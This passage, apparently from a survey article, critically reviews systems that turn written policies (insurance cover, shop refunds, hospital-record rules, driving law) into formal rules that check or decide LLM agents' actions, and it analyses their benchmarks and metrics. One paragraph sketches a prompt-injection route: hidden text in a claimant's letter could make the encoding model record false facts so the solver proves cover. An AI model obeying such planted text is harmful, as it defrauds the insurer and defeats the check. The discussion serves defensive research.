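Kant and colleagues next gave four models expert documentation listing the facts that any claim would supply, which in effect gave them the vocabulary. Three of the four then wrote rules that decided all nine claims correctly in each of five attempts. Part of this improvement came from an easier test, since the claims were now already translated into Prolog and the models could make no mistakes in encoding them. A good vocabulary was also not enough for harder policies. On two fertility benefits from a real student health plan, OpenAI's o1 reached 95% and 87%, but the other three models scored between 37% and 72%. One set of rules by GPT-4o left out a requirement that women aged 39 or over have had a hormone test within the past six months, the kind of missing clause that Peer and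 Stabinger found.

Peer and Stabinger's three gains do not establish their conclusion that the rules are independent and that an expert can therefore correct each in isolation. The gains add up exactly to the total improvement, as they would if the repairs had been made one after another and each gain measured from the previous score. To show independence, Peer and Stabinger would have to make each repair alone, then all of them together, and compare the results. Some repairs depend on others, because an expert cannot write a clause about the cause of a cancellation until the vocabulary has a predicate for causes.

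It is also unclear how much of the 14 points comes from using logic and how much from the human effort. Peer and Stabinger did not give similar help to the models that decided alone, arguing that such models have no intermediate step at which a person could intervene. But an expert who finds "relative" ambiguous could add a clearer definition to the model's instructions. A third condition, giving these models the clarified definitions as ordinary text, would have separated the two effects.

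Peer and Stabinger designed the system and made the corrections themselves, and they call the exercise a proof of concept. An insurer's claims specialist might know the policy better but the logic much less well. The paper does not report how many hours the corrections took, so the experiment cannot show whether they were worth the time. Peer and Stabinger corrected only the travel rules, which had the lowest automatic score and therefore the most room to improve. The dental rules started at 88.64%, so a similar review might have added much less.

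### Changing the model and rewording the claims

Peer and Stabinger then replaced the model that encodes the travel claims, and compared each version of ATA with the same model deciding alone:

| Model | Alone | ATA, uncorrected rules | ATA, corrected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.88% | 72.94% | 87.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.50% | 70.59% | 83.53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.53% | 70.24% | 80.25% |
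| GPT-5 | 68.75% | 70.59% | 84.71% |
| Average | 68.66% | 71.09% | 83.92% |
| Standard deviation between models | 4.89 | 1.07 | 2.49 |

ATA with corrected rules beat every model deciding alone, including the largest. This is the experiment's strongest result because it does not depend on a favourable choice of model.

The small spread with uncorrected rules, 1.07 points, is weaker evidence that ATA will work with future models than Peer and Stabinger suggest. Systems that share many faulty rules will have similar scores whichever model supplies the facts, as in the income-tax test by Nair and colleagues. The spread more than doubled once the corrections had removed some of those faults.

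To test the effect of wording, Peer and Stabinger had Gemini 2.5 Pro paraphrase each travel claim in three ways. The standard deviation of ATA's accuracy rose from 0 to 0.15 points, and that of Flash with reasoning from 1.18 to 1.47. Both changes are small. Instability could also go undetected, because accuracy stays the same when a rewording corrects one verdict and makes another wrong. The share of claims whose verdict changed would have been more informative, especially to claimants, whose payment could depend on their wording.

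Nair and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence on the effect of wording. They rewrote every question in six ways, such as adding distractions or making the customer sound frustrated, and measured accuracy on the rewritten questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on airline baggage fees fell only from 100% to 98% for their logical system, compared with a fall from 38% to 27% for the same model with the fee rules in its prompt.

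### The claims that remained wrong

Even with corrected rules and the best model, ATA still decided about one travel claim in eight incorrectly. Peer and Stabinger do not report how many of these errors came from the rules and how many from the facts, but their other results show that encoding the facts well matters a great deal. With the same corrected rules but the very small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite extracting the facts, ATA scored 76.19%, 11 points lower than with Flash. Peer and Stabinger instead emphasise that a model small enough to run on an insurer's own computers nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro deciding alone.

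Small error rates in encoding can add up quickly when a policy has many conditions. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims, breaks each claim into about 23 true-or-false questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 95.48% of the questions correctly, but got every question right for only 36.90% of claims, close to the 35% expected if errors were independent. A solver needs only the answers on which the verdict depends, so it would reach the correct verdict for more than 36.90% of claims, but the study did not measure how many more by passing the models' answers to a solver.

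The benchmark also shows which errors a solver could fix. For 5.05% of claims, GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly but got the payout wrong when asked separately for a decision. Sound rules applied to those answers would have given the right verdict. They would not have helped identify what caused a loss, which was where all six models tested were weakest. Their accuracy on the event and its cause was between 70.21% and 75.58%. Peer's travel policy requires the same kind of judgement, since it pays only for claims "arising from" sickness or death.

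Accuracy also gives equal weight to two different errors. ATA may pay a claim that the policy excludes because its rules lack an exclusion, or refuse a claimant who is entitled to money because they lack a ground for payment. Because ATA refuses any claim it cannot prove is covered, missing facts will tend to produce refusals. Peer and Stabinger do not report the two errors separately or give the share of claims that the policies covered. Without that share, readers cannot compare ATA's accuracy with that of an agent that refused every claim.

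Peer and Stabinger base their claim that ATA is immune to prompt injection on its design, and they don't report trying any attacks. The design does not protect the facts that the model extracts. If hidden text in Alice's letter made the model record Relative(Alice, Carol) and Sick(Carol), the solver would prove that the policy covers Alice.

### Evidence from other data and newer models

Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment, and outsiders could not repeat it exactly because Peer and Stabinger withheld the claims for privacy reasons. The closest to an independent test is a study by Nair and colleagues, whose system has the same two stages. They tested it on airline fees, taxes, workplace conduct and the salary rules for player transfers in the NBA, the American basketball league. On the NBA rules, the logical system with GPT-OSS-120B judged 48% of 216 sets of transactions correctly,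 compared with 25% for the same model with the rules in its prompt. With the small Granite-4.1 8B, the gap was narrower, at 36% to 32%.

These results support the automatic part of Peer and Stabinger's experiment by showing that uncorrected rules can beat a model that reads the policy directly. They also show that such rules are unpredictable, since the same method was perfect on baggage fees and mostly wrong on taxes. Nair and colleagues did not compare the rules before and after expert correction, so the evidence for the 14-point gain still comes from only one policy and one pair of reviewers.

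The models that ATA outperformed are now more than a year old. Working alone, the six newer models tested for *InsClaimBench* decided between 74.23% and 80.19% of payouts correctly, while claims experts who judged a sample of about a tenth of the case families reached 96.79%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the benchmark's claims, which differ from those used to test ATA, so these scores are not directly comparable with 87.17%. They do suggest that unaided models can still improve on insurance claims. A new test of ATA would need to check whether corrected rules still outperform a current model.

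*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes another later system, in which a language model writes rules for health insurance without a vocabulary prepared by experts. The system reduced the cost of running the model by 44% and improved the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and omissions, by 4.5%. But it needed human labour elsewhere in the pipeline, to train the component that finds the passages governing each medical procedure. About 20 certified specialists marked the relevant passages in 172 policy documents, which produced more than 1.84 million labelled examples. The system only points human reviewers to the relevant rule, and they still make every decision about cover.

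Peer works for Otera, a company that sells automated claims handling and advertises that customers can trace every small decision to source documents. InsureTech Connect, which runs events for the insurance industry, promotes a case in which the insurer Allianz used Otera's "Proof Agent" and reduced the time to settle claims from 29 days to 3.5. It is unclear how closely that product follows ATA. The figure measures only speed, and ATA would be just as fast with uncorrected rules. Allianz reportedly has more than 25,000 policy variants, whereas Peer and Stabinger corrected the rules of one policy.

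## What the agent does when the formal rules are incomplete

Formal rules can be faithful to every sentence they translate and still leave out part of the policy. Designers therefore add a default rule for when the formal rules don't settle a request. The agent can go ahead (default allow), refuse (default deny) or pass the request to a person (default ask). The default only partly solves the problem, because incomplete rules often still prove a verdict, and then the default doesn't apply.

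### Five gaps in the refund rules

Suppose the shop's knowledge base still contains only the two rules given earlier. One allows refunds on unopened goods within 30 days, and the other disallows refunds in all other cases. The shop's full written policy is longer.

The translator may have left out a clause, such as one that allows 60 days for orders placed in December. The vocabulary may also lack a term. If the policy excludes personalised goods but no predicate expresses "personalised", nobody can write the exclusion, and the model that encodes each request cannot record that a kettle is engraved. Or a term may be vague. For example, people could disagree about whether a kettle is "unopened" when its box is torn but the seal is intact.

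Some requirements concern speech or intent, such as a ban on talking customers out of a refund. A tool-call check covers only the payment call and its arguments, so it cannot detect the agent's persuasion. The policy's writers may also not have foreseen a situation. For example, if the courier loses the parcel, the customer has nothing to return. Comparing the rules with the policy will not reveal this gap, because the policy has it too.

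| Gap | Request | What the rules prove | Default allow | Default deny | Default ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause left out | Sealed kettle, ordered in December, day 45 | No refund | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Missing term | Sealed, engraved kettle, day 12 | Refund | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Vague term | Torn box, seal intact, day 12 | Nothing | Paid | Refused | A clerk decides |
| Requirement about speech | Sealed kettle, day 12, after the agent tried to talk the customer out of it | Refund | Paid | Paid | Paid |
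| Unforeseen situation | Parcel lost before delivery | Nothing | Paid | Refused | A clerk decides |

The default changes the outcome in only two of the five cases. The agent denies the December customer a refund that the shop owes her and grants the buyer of the engraved kettle one that the shop doesn't owe, with a valid proof each time. A clerk sees neither request, even under default ask, because the agent asks only when the rules prove nothing. The clerk sees the torn-box request only if the encoding model leaves Unopened(kettle) undecided. If the model encodes it as true or false, the rules settle that case too.

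The December request is refused because one rule refuses whatever the other doesn't grant. Without that rule, the reasoner would reach no decision on day 45, and the request would go to a clerk, who could find the December clause in the policy. But the clerk would also receive every request that the shop rightly refuses. In the month of 1,000 requests described earlier, the rules granted 450 and refused 250. Dropping the refusals would send the clerk 550 requests instead of 300 and cut the share decided without a clerk from 70% to 45%. The engraved kettle would still be refunded, because the rule that grants refunds is too broad.

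### Unproved as false, or as unknown

Designers also choose how the agent treats a claim it can't prove. Under the closed-world reading the claim is false, while under the open-world reading it is unknown unless its opposite can be proved. The closed-world reading suits complete records. If the shop's database lists every order and a customer has none in it, she ordered nothing. This reading suits customers' messages badly, because people leave out facts when they don't know that they matter. A designer can use both readings in one agent, so that a missing order means the customer ordered nothing, but facts about the box stay unknown when her message doesn't describe it.

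Under the open-world reading, a new fact can settle an undecided question but can't undo a conclusion that already follows. Under the closed-world reading, a new fact can undo a conclusion, which is why logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. For example, a customer who forgets to mention that the box is sealed is refused a refund, but she would get one if she added that fact. This is harmless if she learns which fact was missing, but a refusal without an explanation gives her no reason to write again.

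Under the closed-world reading, whether the agent allows or denies when a fact is missing depends on what the system tries to prove. Peer and Stabinger's insurance system tries to prove that the policy covers a claim, so it refuses the claim if a fact is missing. A tool-call check usually tries to prove a violation, so a missing fact means it allows the action.

### Which rules became checks in a hospital-records test

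Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how much of a policy they could turn into deterministic checks. They used MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks for agents, such as looking up patient records and ordering medication. The benchmark had no safety policy, so they generated one with 88 rules, 50 drafted by GPT-5.2 and 38 produced by an automated hazard analysis.

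| What became of the rule | Rules |
|---|---|
| Out of scope (background information, a demand on the wider system, or something the tools cannot do) | 31 |
| In scope, but no symbolic check could enforce it | 23 |
| Enforceable, but only with medical knowledge | 10 |
| Already enforced by the benchmark's software | 1 |
| Coded by hand as a check | 23 |

Symbolic checks could enforce 34 of the 57 rules in scope (60%), compared with 82% in a benchmark for airline customer service and 94% in one for a car's voice assistant. The medical policy is less realistic than a hospital's own because no clinician wrote or reviewed it.

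Across the three benchmarks, Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule that they could not enforce symbolically. The first concerns manner, such as staying neutral. The second forbids the agent from making up information. The third requires it to follow a conversational procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The fourth depends on common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to judge what counts as asking.

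Designers can make some of these rules checkable by rewriting them. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This replaces the vague term with a test that a program can easily run, but it changes the meaning of the airline's rule, because a customer who writes "I want something for the four hours I lost" would get nothing.

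The ten medical rules failed instead because the team had no expert to list the details these rules covered, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A better logic or solver would not have supplied those details.

Even an enforceable rule can be checked only if the tool call includes the relevant fact. The airline benchmark's cancellation function takes only a ticket number, so a check can't tell whether the ticket belongs to the person asking. Hong and colleagues added the user's identity as a second argument. They had to add similar arguments to six of the eight medical tools. In effect, these arguments add missing vocabulary to the agent's tool calls.

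The checks did not make the agent less useful. GPT-5 completed 64% of the medical tasks when it composed its own web requests, 59% with eight purpose-built tools, and 67% with the same tools plus the 23 checks. The improvement with checks was statistically significant compared with the unchecked tools, but not compared with the web requests. Based on the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent sees from the error message which rule it broke, then often finds a permitted way to finish.

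With the unchecked tools, the agent broke at least one of the coded rules in 23% of tasks, although its prompt contained the whole policy. With the checks, it broke none of the coded rules, because the checks blocked any violation of them. The checks allowed everything else by default, and the experiment did not measure how often the agent broke the rest of the policy.

### Cedar rules that blocked almost every write

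Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had Gemini 3 Pro translate the same policy into Cedar, a language in which each rule permits or forbids actions. A deterministic program checked the translation for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and another language model judged whether it matched the policy. Claude Opus 4.7 added more rules, which it copied from the software that Hong and colleagues had written for their own experiment.

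The rule set starts with a rule that permits every action, and the prohibitions override it. An action that no prohibition covers therefore goes ahead, but if the policy engine fails, the system blocks the action.

Mondl and colleagues say that their Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded checks, but they don't report how many of the policy's 88 rules the Cedar rules cover. According to their labels, the printed Cedar rules come from 17 of the 56 numbered points in the policy file. One point can contain several rules, so this count can't be compared directly with 23 out of 88. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they concern how the agent presents itself, frames its clinical reasoning, narrates its work and refuses misuse. The translator also left out a ban on claiming success without verifying it, because checking it would require understanding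 the agent's sentences.

To test the rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the Cedar engine and noted which calls it would have denied. Across six sets of runs, the engine blocked 352 of the 358 runs that attempted to write to a patient's record, with a rate between 94% and 100% in each set. Two rules produced the most denials, 416 each. One requires the user to confirm a write, and the other requires the agent to restate the patient's identity first.

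These were the same 416 calls. Both rules test a single flag, which is true only if the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in the latest message. The rules differ only when the flag is missing. The confirmation rule then treats the write as unconfirmed and blocks it, which is a closed-world reading. The identity rule applies only if the flag is present and false, so when it is missing, the default applies and allows the write. The two rules therefore treat missing information in opposite ways despite having almost the same purpose. The replay could not expose this because the flag was always present.

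A high block rate could mean that a sensible rule is strictly enforced or that the agent can never update a record. The replay can't distinguish these cases, and Mondl and colleagues state that they measured enforcement coverage, not the agent's usefulness. In live use, an agent whose write is denied could restate the patient's identity, ask for confirmation and try again, but a recorded agent only repeats what it did before.

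In the original runs by Hong and colleagues, a language model played the user and could have given confirmation. It had the patient details needed for authorisation. The software also included a tool that asks the user to reply "CONFIRM", according to comments in the Cedar rules. The replay has no user to answer a new question. Mondl and colleagues don't report checking the flag against the transcripts, so some of the 416 denied calls may have followed a confirmation that their software failed to detect.

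The Cedar rules could prevent a lot of useful work. They blocked 167 of the 300 ordinary runs that already had the hand-coded checks. If every denial had ended the run, at most 133 runs (44%) could have succeeded, compared with the 67% that Hong and colleagues measured. If the agent had recovered from every denial, the only effect might have been an extra message. Only a live test could show where the true figure lies between these extremes.

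In several other Cedar rules, the translators filled gaps with their own decisions. The policy's instruction to retrieve only what the agent needs is vague, so Mondl and colleagues chose a limit of 50 records. The Cedar rule forbids any search for more than that, and it produced 139 denials. The policy also tells the agent to confirm with the user before creating an entry that resembles an existing one. The recordings contained no marker for that confirmation, so the Cedar rule forbids all duplicates. This makes the rule stricter than the policy, unlike in the refund shop, where a missing term made the rule more lenient.

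Another rule, which produced 346 denials, forbids further tool calls after a tool returns an error. It translates an instruction to stop, report the failure and propose safe next steps. But the hand-coded checks return an error so that the agent can correct itself and try again, and Hong and colleagues credited those second attempts with raising task completion. An agent under both sets of rules could be denied the second attempt.

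Cedar can block a run in which the agent writes nothing, although Mondl and colleagues claim it can't. Their totals include 94 such runs with the unchecked tools. The rules about large searches and tool errors also apply to reading, so part of the overall block rate reflects restrictions on looking things up.

### Reporting a weaker conclusion

When an agent can't prove the strongest conclusion, it can report the strongest one its evidence supports instead of acting or refusing. For the kettle in the torn box, the agent could report that the customer returned it in time and that only its condition is in doubt. The clerk would then have to examine the box but not the dates.

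In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) built a system of this kind for reviewing records. Before the review begins, the system fixes one or more "evidence routes" for each possible conclusion. Each route is a combination of checks sufficient to justify that conclusion. For example, the shop might accept either a photograph of the intact seal or a warehouse inspection. A separate program records each check as true, false or unknown, and publishes a conclusion only if every check on at least one of that conclusion's routes has the required result. Because the routes are fixed in advance, an agent can't relax the requirements after a check fails.

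The tests of PRIME used 480 tasks made from public records on software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength. The agent scored 33.3, 66.7 or 100 for the strongest conclusion that it reported and the records supported, and zero if the records didn't support its conclusion. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024.

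| System | Unsupported conclusions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that sees the routes and its own results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| The same, with unsupported conclusions blocked | 0% | 30.1 |
| The same, with advice on which checks to run next | 0% | 45.5 |
| The same, with the program running the remaining checks | 0% | 59.2 |

The zeros were guaranteed because the benchmark scored conclusions by the same rules that PRIME enforced, so the scores are more informative. Blocking unsupported conclusions reduced the average score by about eight points, because agents settled for weak conclusions and stopped. Advice more than made up the loss, and running the remaining checks brought the score to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks. A system that withholds doubtful verdicts therefore also needs a way to seek the missing evidence. In the shop, that might mean asking the customer for a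 photograph before calling the clerk.

The guarantee weakens when a language model judges the evidence. PRIME reported unsupported conclusions in 4.6% of tasks in a 240-task version where models had to interpret text. Requiring a second, agreeing judgement reduced this to 0.8%, while the average score fell from 57.5 to 55.1. For example, an agent that is unsure whether a torn box counts as unopened can ask twice, but the two answers may agree and still be wrong.

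Falling back on a weaker conclusion also doesn't help when the rules omit a clause. Khosravi and Huo had a model write rules from the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results, and compared the verdicts on 1,999 registered trials with those of an independent tracker. Seventy verdicts were stronger than the tracker's, and 55 of these involved a certificate that can extend the deadline. The generated rules had no clause for the extension. As with the shop's December orders, nothing was left unproved, so nothing triggered a more cautious verdict.

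A second set of rules for the same regulation made fewer such errors (1.8% compared with 3.5%), but it reached a conclusion on only 26.3% of trials, compared with 92.4% for the first. Anyone comparing incomplete rule sets by error rate also needs to know how many cases each one leaves undecided.

Weaker conclusions are most useful when someone can act on them. An analyst can start work on a vulnerability report that is only partly ready for investigation. But a shop either pays a refund or doesn't, so concluding that the item was returned in time saves the clerk some work without settling the customer's request.

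### Leaving vague terms to a model

A designer can also accept that no formula will capture "unopened" and have a language model judge that one condition, while the rest of the program stays fixed. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) does this by turning a written policy into Python code. Ordinary code selects the relevant text, counts, compares numbers and combines the answers, and small language models answer narrow questions that the code can't settle.

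One of their test policies requires a customer-support agent to escalate a conversation when the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, even in different words. A model can judge whether two messages make the same request, and the code counts how many times it was made. For the kettle, a model would judge from the customer's description whether the seal was intact, and the code would check the dates. Because the program reads whole conversations, it can also test requirements about what is said, which a check on the payment call can't do.

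A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program and looks for gaps by comparing it with the policy. It invents cases where the two might give different verdicts, such as a case involving an omitted exception. A case joins the training set only if a second reading of the policy gives the same verdict. Mazza and Levi explain that a fixed set of examples would not reveal gaps reliably, because a program can omit a rarely used clause and lose little accuracy. The invented cases improved accuracy by about four to six points on three of the four test tasks and made no difference on the fourth.

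With GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model used to answer the narrow questions, the programs scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on the four tasks. The same model scored between 0.38 and 0.60 when it applied the whole policy at once. Larger reasoning models did better without any program, with GPT-5.5 scoring between 0.82 and 0.94, but they were less consistent than the programs. On a task about which parts of a dashboard a user meant, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs for 37% of the examples, compared with 5% to 7% for the programs run on two open models.

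This remedy loses the proof, because no solver establishes that the program matches the policy. Reviewers can still see which narrow question led to a verdict and verify the code that combined the answers. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on how the stronger model interprets the policy. If that model wrongly interprets the policy to mean that a torn box always counts as opened, it will build the mistake into the program and then approve the result.

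Vague terms carry a further risk because the questions have fixed sets of answers, typically two. A model has to call the torn box opened or unopened even when a careful clerk would hesitate. A designer could add "unclear" as a third answer and send those cases to the clerk, but Mazza and Levi did not test how well small models would use that answer.

### Enlarging the vocabulary

When a term is missing rather than vague, the obvious fix is to add it. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers translated Virginia's driving laws into a logic with operators for time, such as "always" and "until". Two language models each wrote two versions of a law. A program then found sequences of events that some versions allowed and others forbade, and a model judged which sequences the law allowed. The two models that wrote the versions revised them until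 they agreed closely enough.

Saha and colleagues translated 108 sections of law into formulas, using only terms from a list of 352 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had compiled from the laws. The process reached a stable result for 107 sections, though one result was a formula that nothing could violate. For each of the other 106, human reviewers took one of the shortest sequences of events that the formula forbade and judged whether the law forbade it too. They judged that it did in 89 cases, or 84%. A correct translation must pass this test, but a formula that passes may still permit other conduct that the law forbids.

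The main limitation Saha and colleagues observed was missing vocabulary. One law defines aggressive driving through several acts, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. The list of terms had only one entry for aggressive driving, so the translation amounted to "never drive aggressively". Other translations lost distances and speeds because the list had no terms for them.

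The reviewers' test would not catch this kind of gap, because the shortest violation of "never drive aggressively" is a moment of aggressive driving, which the law certainly forbids. Comparing several versions wouldn't catch it either, since all the writers work from the same list. A shop could make the same mistake with a predicate Eligible(x) and the rule Eligible(x) → Refund(x). The rule matches the policy and the proof is valid, but a language model makes the whole decision during case encoding, when it decides who is eligible.

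Saha and colleagues propose better lists of terms as future work and did not test whether a larger list would improve the translations. The hand repairs to an insurance policy described earlier are better evidence that vocabulary affects accuracy, since changes to the vocabulary produced most of the gain. But each new predicate gives the model another question to answer about every case, and so another chance to record a false fact. A shop that sells two engraved kettles a year might therefore do better to leave "personalised" out of the vocabulary and send all engraved goods to the clerk, if its order records identify them.

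A new term can't resolve a situation that the policy's writers never considered. The agent could use a predicate LostInTransit(x) to record what happened to the missing parcel, but the owner would still have to decide whether the shop or the customer bears the loss. Once the owner decides, the translator could add a clause, and the agent would no longer apply the default to later customers whose parcels are lost.

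## How stricter checks on translation leave more cases undecided

A default rule matters only when the system leaves a request undecided, and designers can influence how often that happens. They can have the system withhold its verdict, or abstain, whenever a translation looks doubtful, for example because a second model translated the same message differently. Abstention prevents some wrong verdicts but also withholds some right ones, since a translation that looks doubtful may be correct. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which describes a system where one model defends an answer and another attacks it, traces the idea to the "reject option", a classical trade-off between error rate and rejection rate.

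### How Amazon's product compares translations

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks review a chatbot's draft answers. Suppose the shop's chatbot drafts "Your kettle arrived 12 days ago and is unopened, so you can have a refund." A language model translates this into a premise P, Unopened(kettle) ∧ Days(kettle) = 12, and a conclusion C, Refund(kettle). The solver then tests whether C follows from P and the stored rules.

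An, Bayless and colleagues (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a safeguard that comes before this test. Several models, three in their main experiment, translate the same text independently, and the solver compares the translations. Each pair of premise and conclusion gets a confidence score:

> confidence(P, C) = (number of translations T for which T ⊨ (P → C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / k

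Here k is the number of translations. The score is the share of translations from which "if P, then C" follows, excluding any that make P false. Without that exclusion, a translation that recorded the box as opened would count as agreeing, because a false premise implies any conclusion.

If two models conclude that the shop owes a refund and the third concludes that it doesn't, the first reading scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so the product gives no verdict.

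The formula tests entailment in only one direction, which is looser than requiring equivalent translations. Suppose the third model leaves out the 12 days and writes Unopened(kettle) → Refund(kettle). This broader claim entails the narrower one that the other two models wrote, so the narrower claim scores 3/3 and goes to the solver. Only the broader claim, which scores 1/3, counts as ambiguous.

All the translations also use the same vocabulary, and the solver applies the same stored rules to each. Checking whether they agree can therefore expose a mistake in how a case was encoded, but not a fault in the knowledge base, such as an error in the condition Days(x) < 30.

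The product reports one of seven findings for each claim. It goes through the conditions in this order and stops at the first that holds:

| Finding | Condition |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long to process |
| Translation ambiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold |
| No translations | The models cannot express the text in the stored vocabulary |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
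| Invalid | The rules and premises prove the conclusion false |
| Valid | The rules and premises prove the conclusion true |
| Satisfiable | They prove neither |

A made-up example shows the purpose of the last finding. A park charges $50 for admission, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The obvious calculation supports that answer, since the discount lowers the price to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75.

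But the park also sells credits at $0.60 that are each worth $1 towards admission. Using them cuts the senior discount to 25%, which raises the price before tax to $38.125. If she pays $15 of that with credits that cost her $9, however, her total with tax is about $35.34. The solver found one scenario where she gets in and one where she doesn't, so it returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both dismissed the credits because they reduce the discount, and accepted the chatbot's answer.

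### What three-way agreement costs

To test the product, An, Bayless and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that the system should not accept, most of which they made by deleting a condition, reversing an answer or merging contradictory answers. They acknowledge that chatbots may make different mistakes in practice. They ran each of the 563 answers through the system three times, giving 1,689 decisions.

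The table compares the product with a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, that read the policy and judged the answers itself. Recall is the share of correct answers that a method accepts. The share of answers accepted and the share of acceptances that are wrong are calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Right acceptances | Wrong acceptances | Answers accepted | Acceptances that are wrong | Recall | "Soundness" |
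|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 10.6% | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 12.1% | 6.8% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 20.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 622 | 49 | 39.7% | 7.3% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| Accept nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | none | 0% | 100% |

Requiring all three translations to agree, instead of relying on one, prevented 17 wrong acceptances but lost 148 right ones, nearly nine for each error avoided. Disagreement between translations is therefore a weak sign that an acceptance is wrong. If nearly all the cases accepted under the stricter rule were also accepted with a single translation, about 10% of the acceptances it removed were wrong, compared with 5.6% of those it kept.

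Even that difference is uncertain, because it rests on very few errors. With 10 wrong acceptances out of 179, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 10%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the 1,689 decisions come from repeated runs on the same 563 answers. The Sonnet judge accepted almost four times as many answers as the strict version, and the results don't establish that an answer the strict version accepts is more likely to be right than one the judge accepts.

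The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the chatbot errs. A third of the test answers were wrong. If only one in ten were wrong and the methods otherwise performed the same, about 1.3% of the answers the strict version accepted would be wrong, compared with 1.9% for one translation and 1.7% for the judge. The strict version would still leave 86% of answers unapproved.

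### Why a system that accepts nothing scores 100%

In logic, a sound system never proves anything false. An and colleagues borrow the word for a different quantity:

> soundness = 1 − (wrong acceptances / all decisions)

The denominator includes every answer the system declined to accept. If a is the share of answers accepted and e is the share of those acceptances that are wrong, the formula is the same as

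> soundness = 1 − a × e

A system can therefore raise its score by being right more often when it accepts an answer, or by accepting fewer answers. For the strict version, a × e is 0.106 × 0.056, or about 0.6%. For the Sonnet judge, it is 0.397 × 0.073, or 2.9%. The judge's figure is almost five times as large, mainly because it accepted 3.7 times as many answers, while the answers it accepted were wrong only 1.3 times as often.

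Random abstention would be enough to reach the 99% soundness target that Amazon's researchers set, even though it does nothing to find errors. If a shop used the Sonnet judge but discarded two of every three acceptances at random, it would keep, on average, 207 correct acceptances and 16 wrong ones. Its soundness would be 99.0% and its recall 18.3%, slightly higher than the product's recall at either threshold.

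LINC, the 2023 system that takes the majority result of several translations, was the only other method in the comparison to pass 99%. It scored 99.9%, accepting 75 correct answers and one incorrect one. But it failed to formalise 696 of the 1,689 cases and accepted only 6.6% of the correct answers.

The researchers acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall. They chose the measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved. That is reasonable for the company, but a customer who has just received an approval needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which is *e*. The company also needs to know *a* to see how much work remains.

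### Better rules and second attempts

A language model wrote the formal rules behind these results, and the researchers used them without correcting them. Some of the missing recall may therefore come from faults in the knowledge base that comparing translations could not have fixed.

A small case study supports this. It tested a formalised version of Ryanair's refund policy on 44 correct answers and 18 faulty ones, before and after a person revised the rules with Amazon's vetting tools. The original rules accepted 11 correct answers and two faulty ones, while the revised rules accepted 20 correct answers and no faulty ones. Correcting the rules thus raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and also reduced wrong acceptances, whereas changing the confidence threshold improves one at the expense of the other. One recurring fault arose when an exception appeared in a different part of the document from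 the general rule. The translated rules denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and granted one to anyone whom the airline had refused to board, so a passenger in both groups got the finding "impossible".

The revision took several person-hours. Sixty-two answers are too few for a precise estimate, and the person revising the rules could see about two-thirds of them.

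The product can also return its finding to the chatbot's model, which rewrites the answer and submits it again. With vetted rules from six businesses, three rounds raised the share of answers the product judged valid from 9% to 46%. On the ConditionalQA test, ten rounds raised it only from 10.5% to 23.6%. The researchers don't establish why the results differed, though the vetting probably helped.

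These gains are not the same as recovered recall. Some rewritten answers were wrong at first and became right. Others became valid by adding a condition, as when "you can have a refund" becomes "you can have a refund if the box is unopened". This is an improvement for a chatbot, but an agent that has to pay or refuse the refund still doesn't know whether the box is unopened.

How well rewriting works depends on why the product withheld approval. Within five rounds, rewriting produced a "valid" finding for 83.3% of answers first found "invalid" and 68.8% of those first found "satisfiable", but for only 24.6% of those with ambiguous translations. So the answers that fail a stricter agreement threshold are among the hardest to fix by rewording. The researchers found it more effective to change the rules, for example when two stored variables overlapped in meaning and the models chose between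 them inconsistently.

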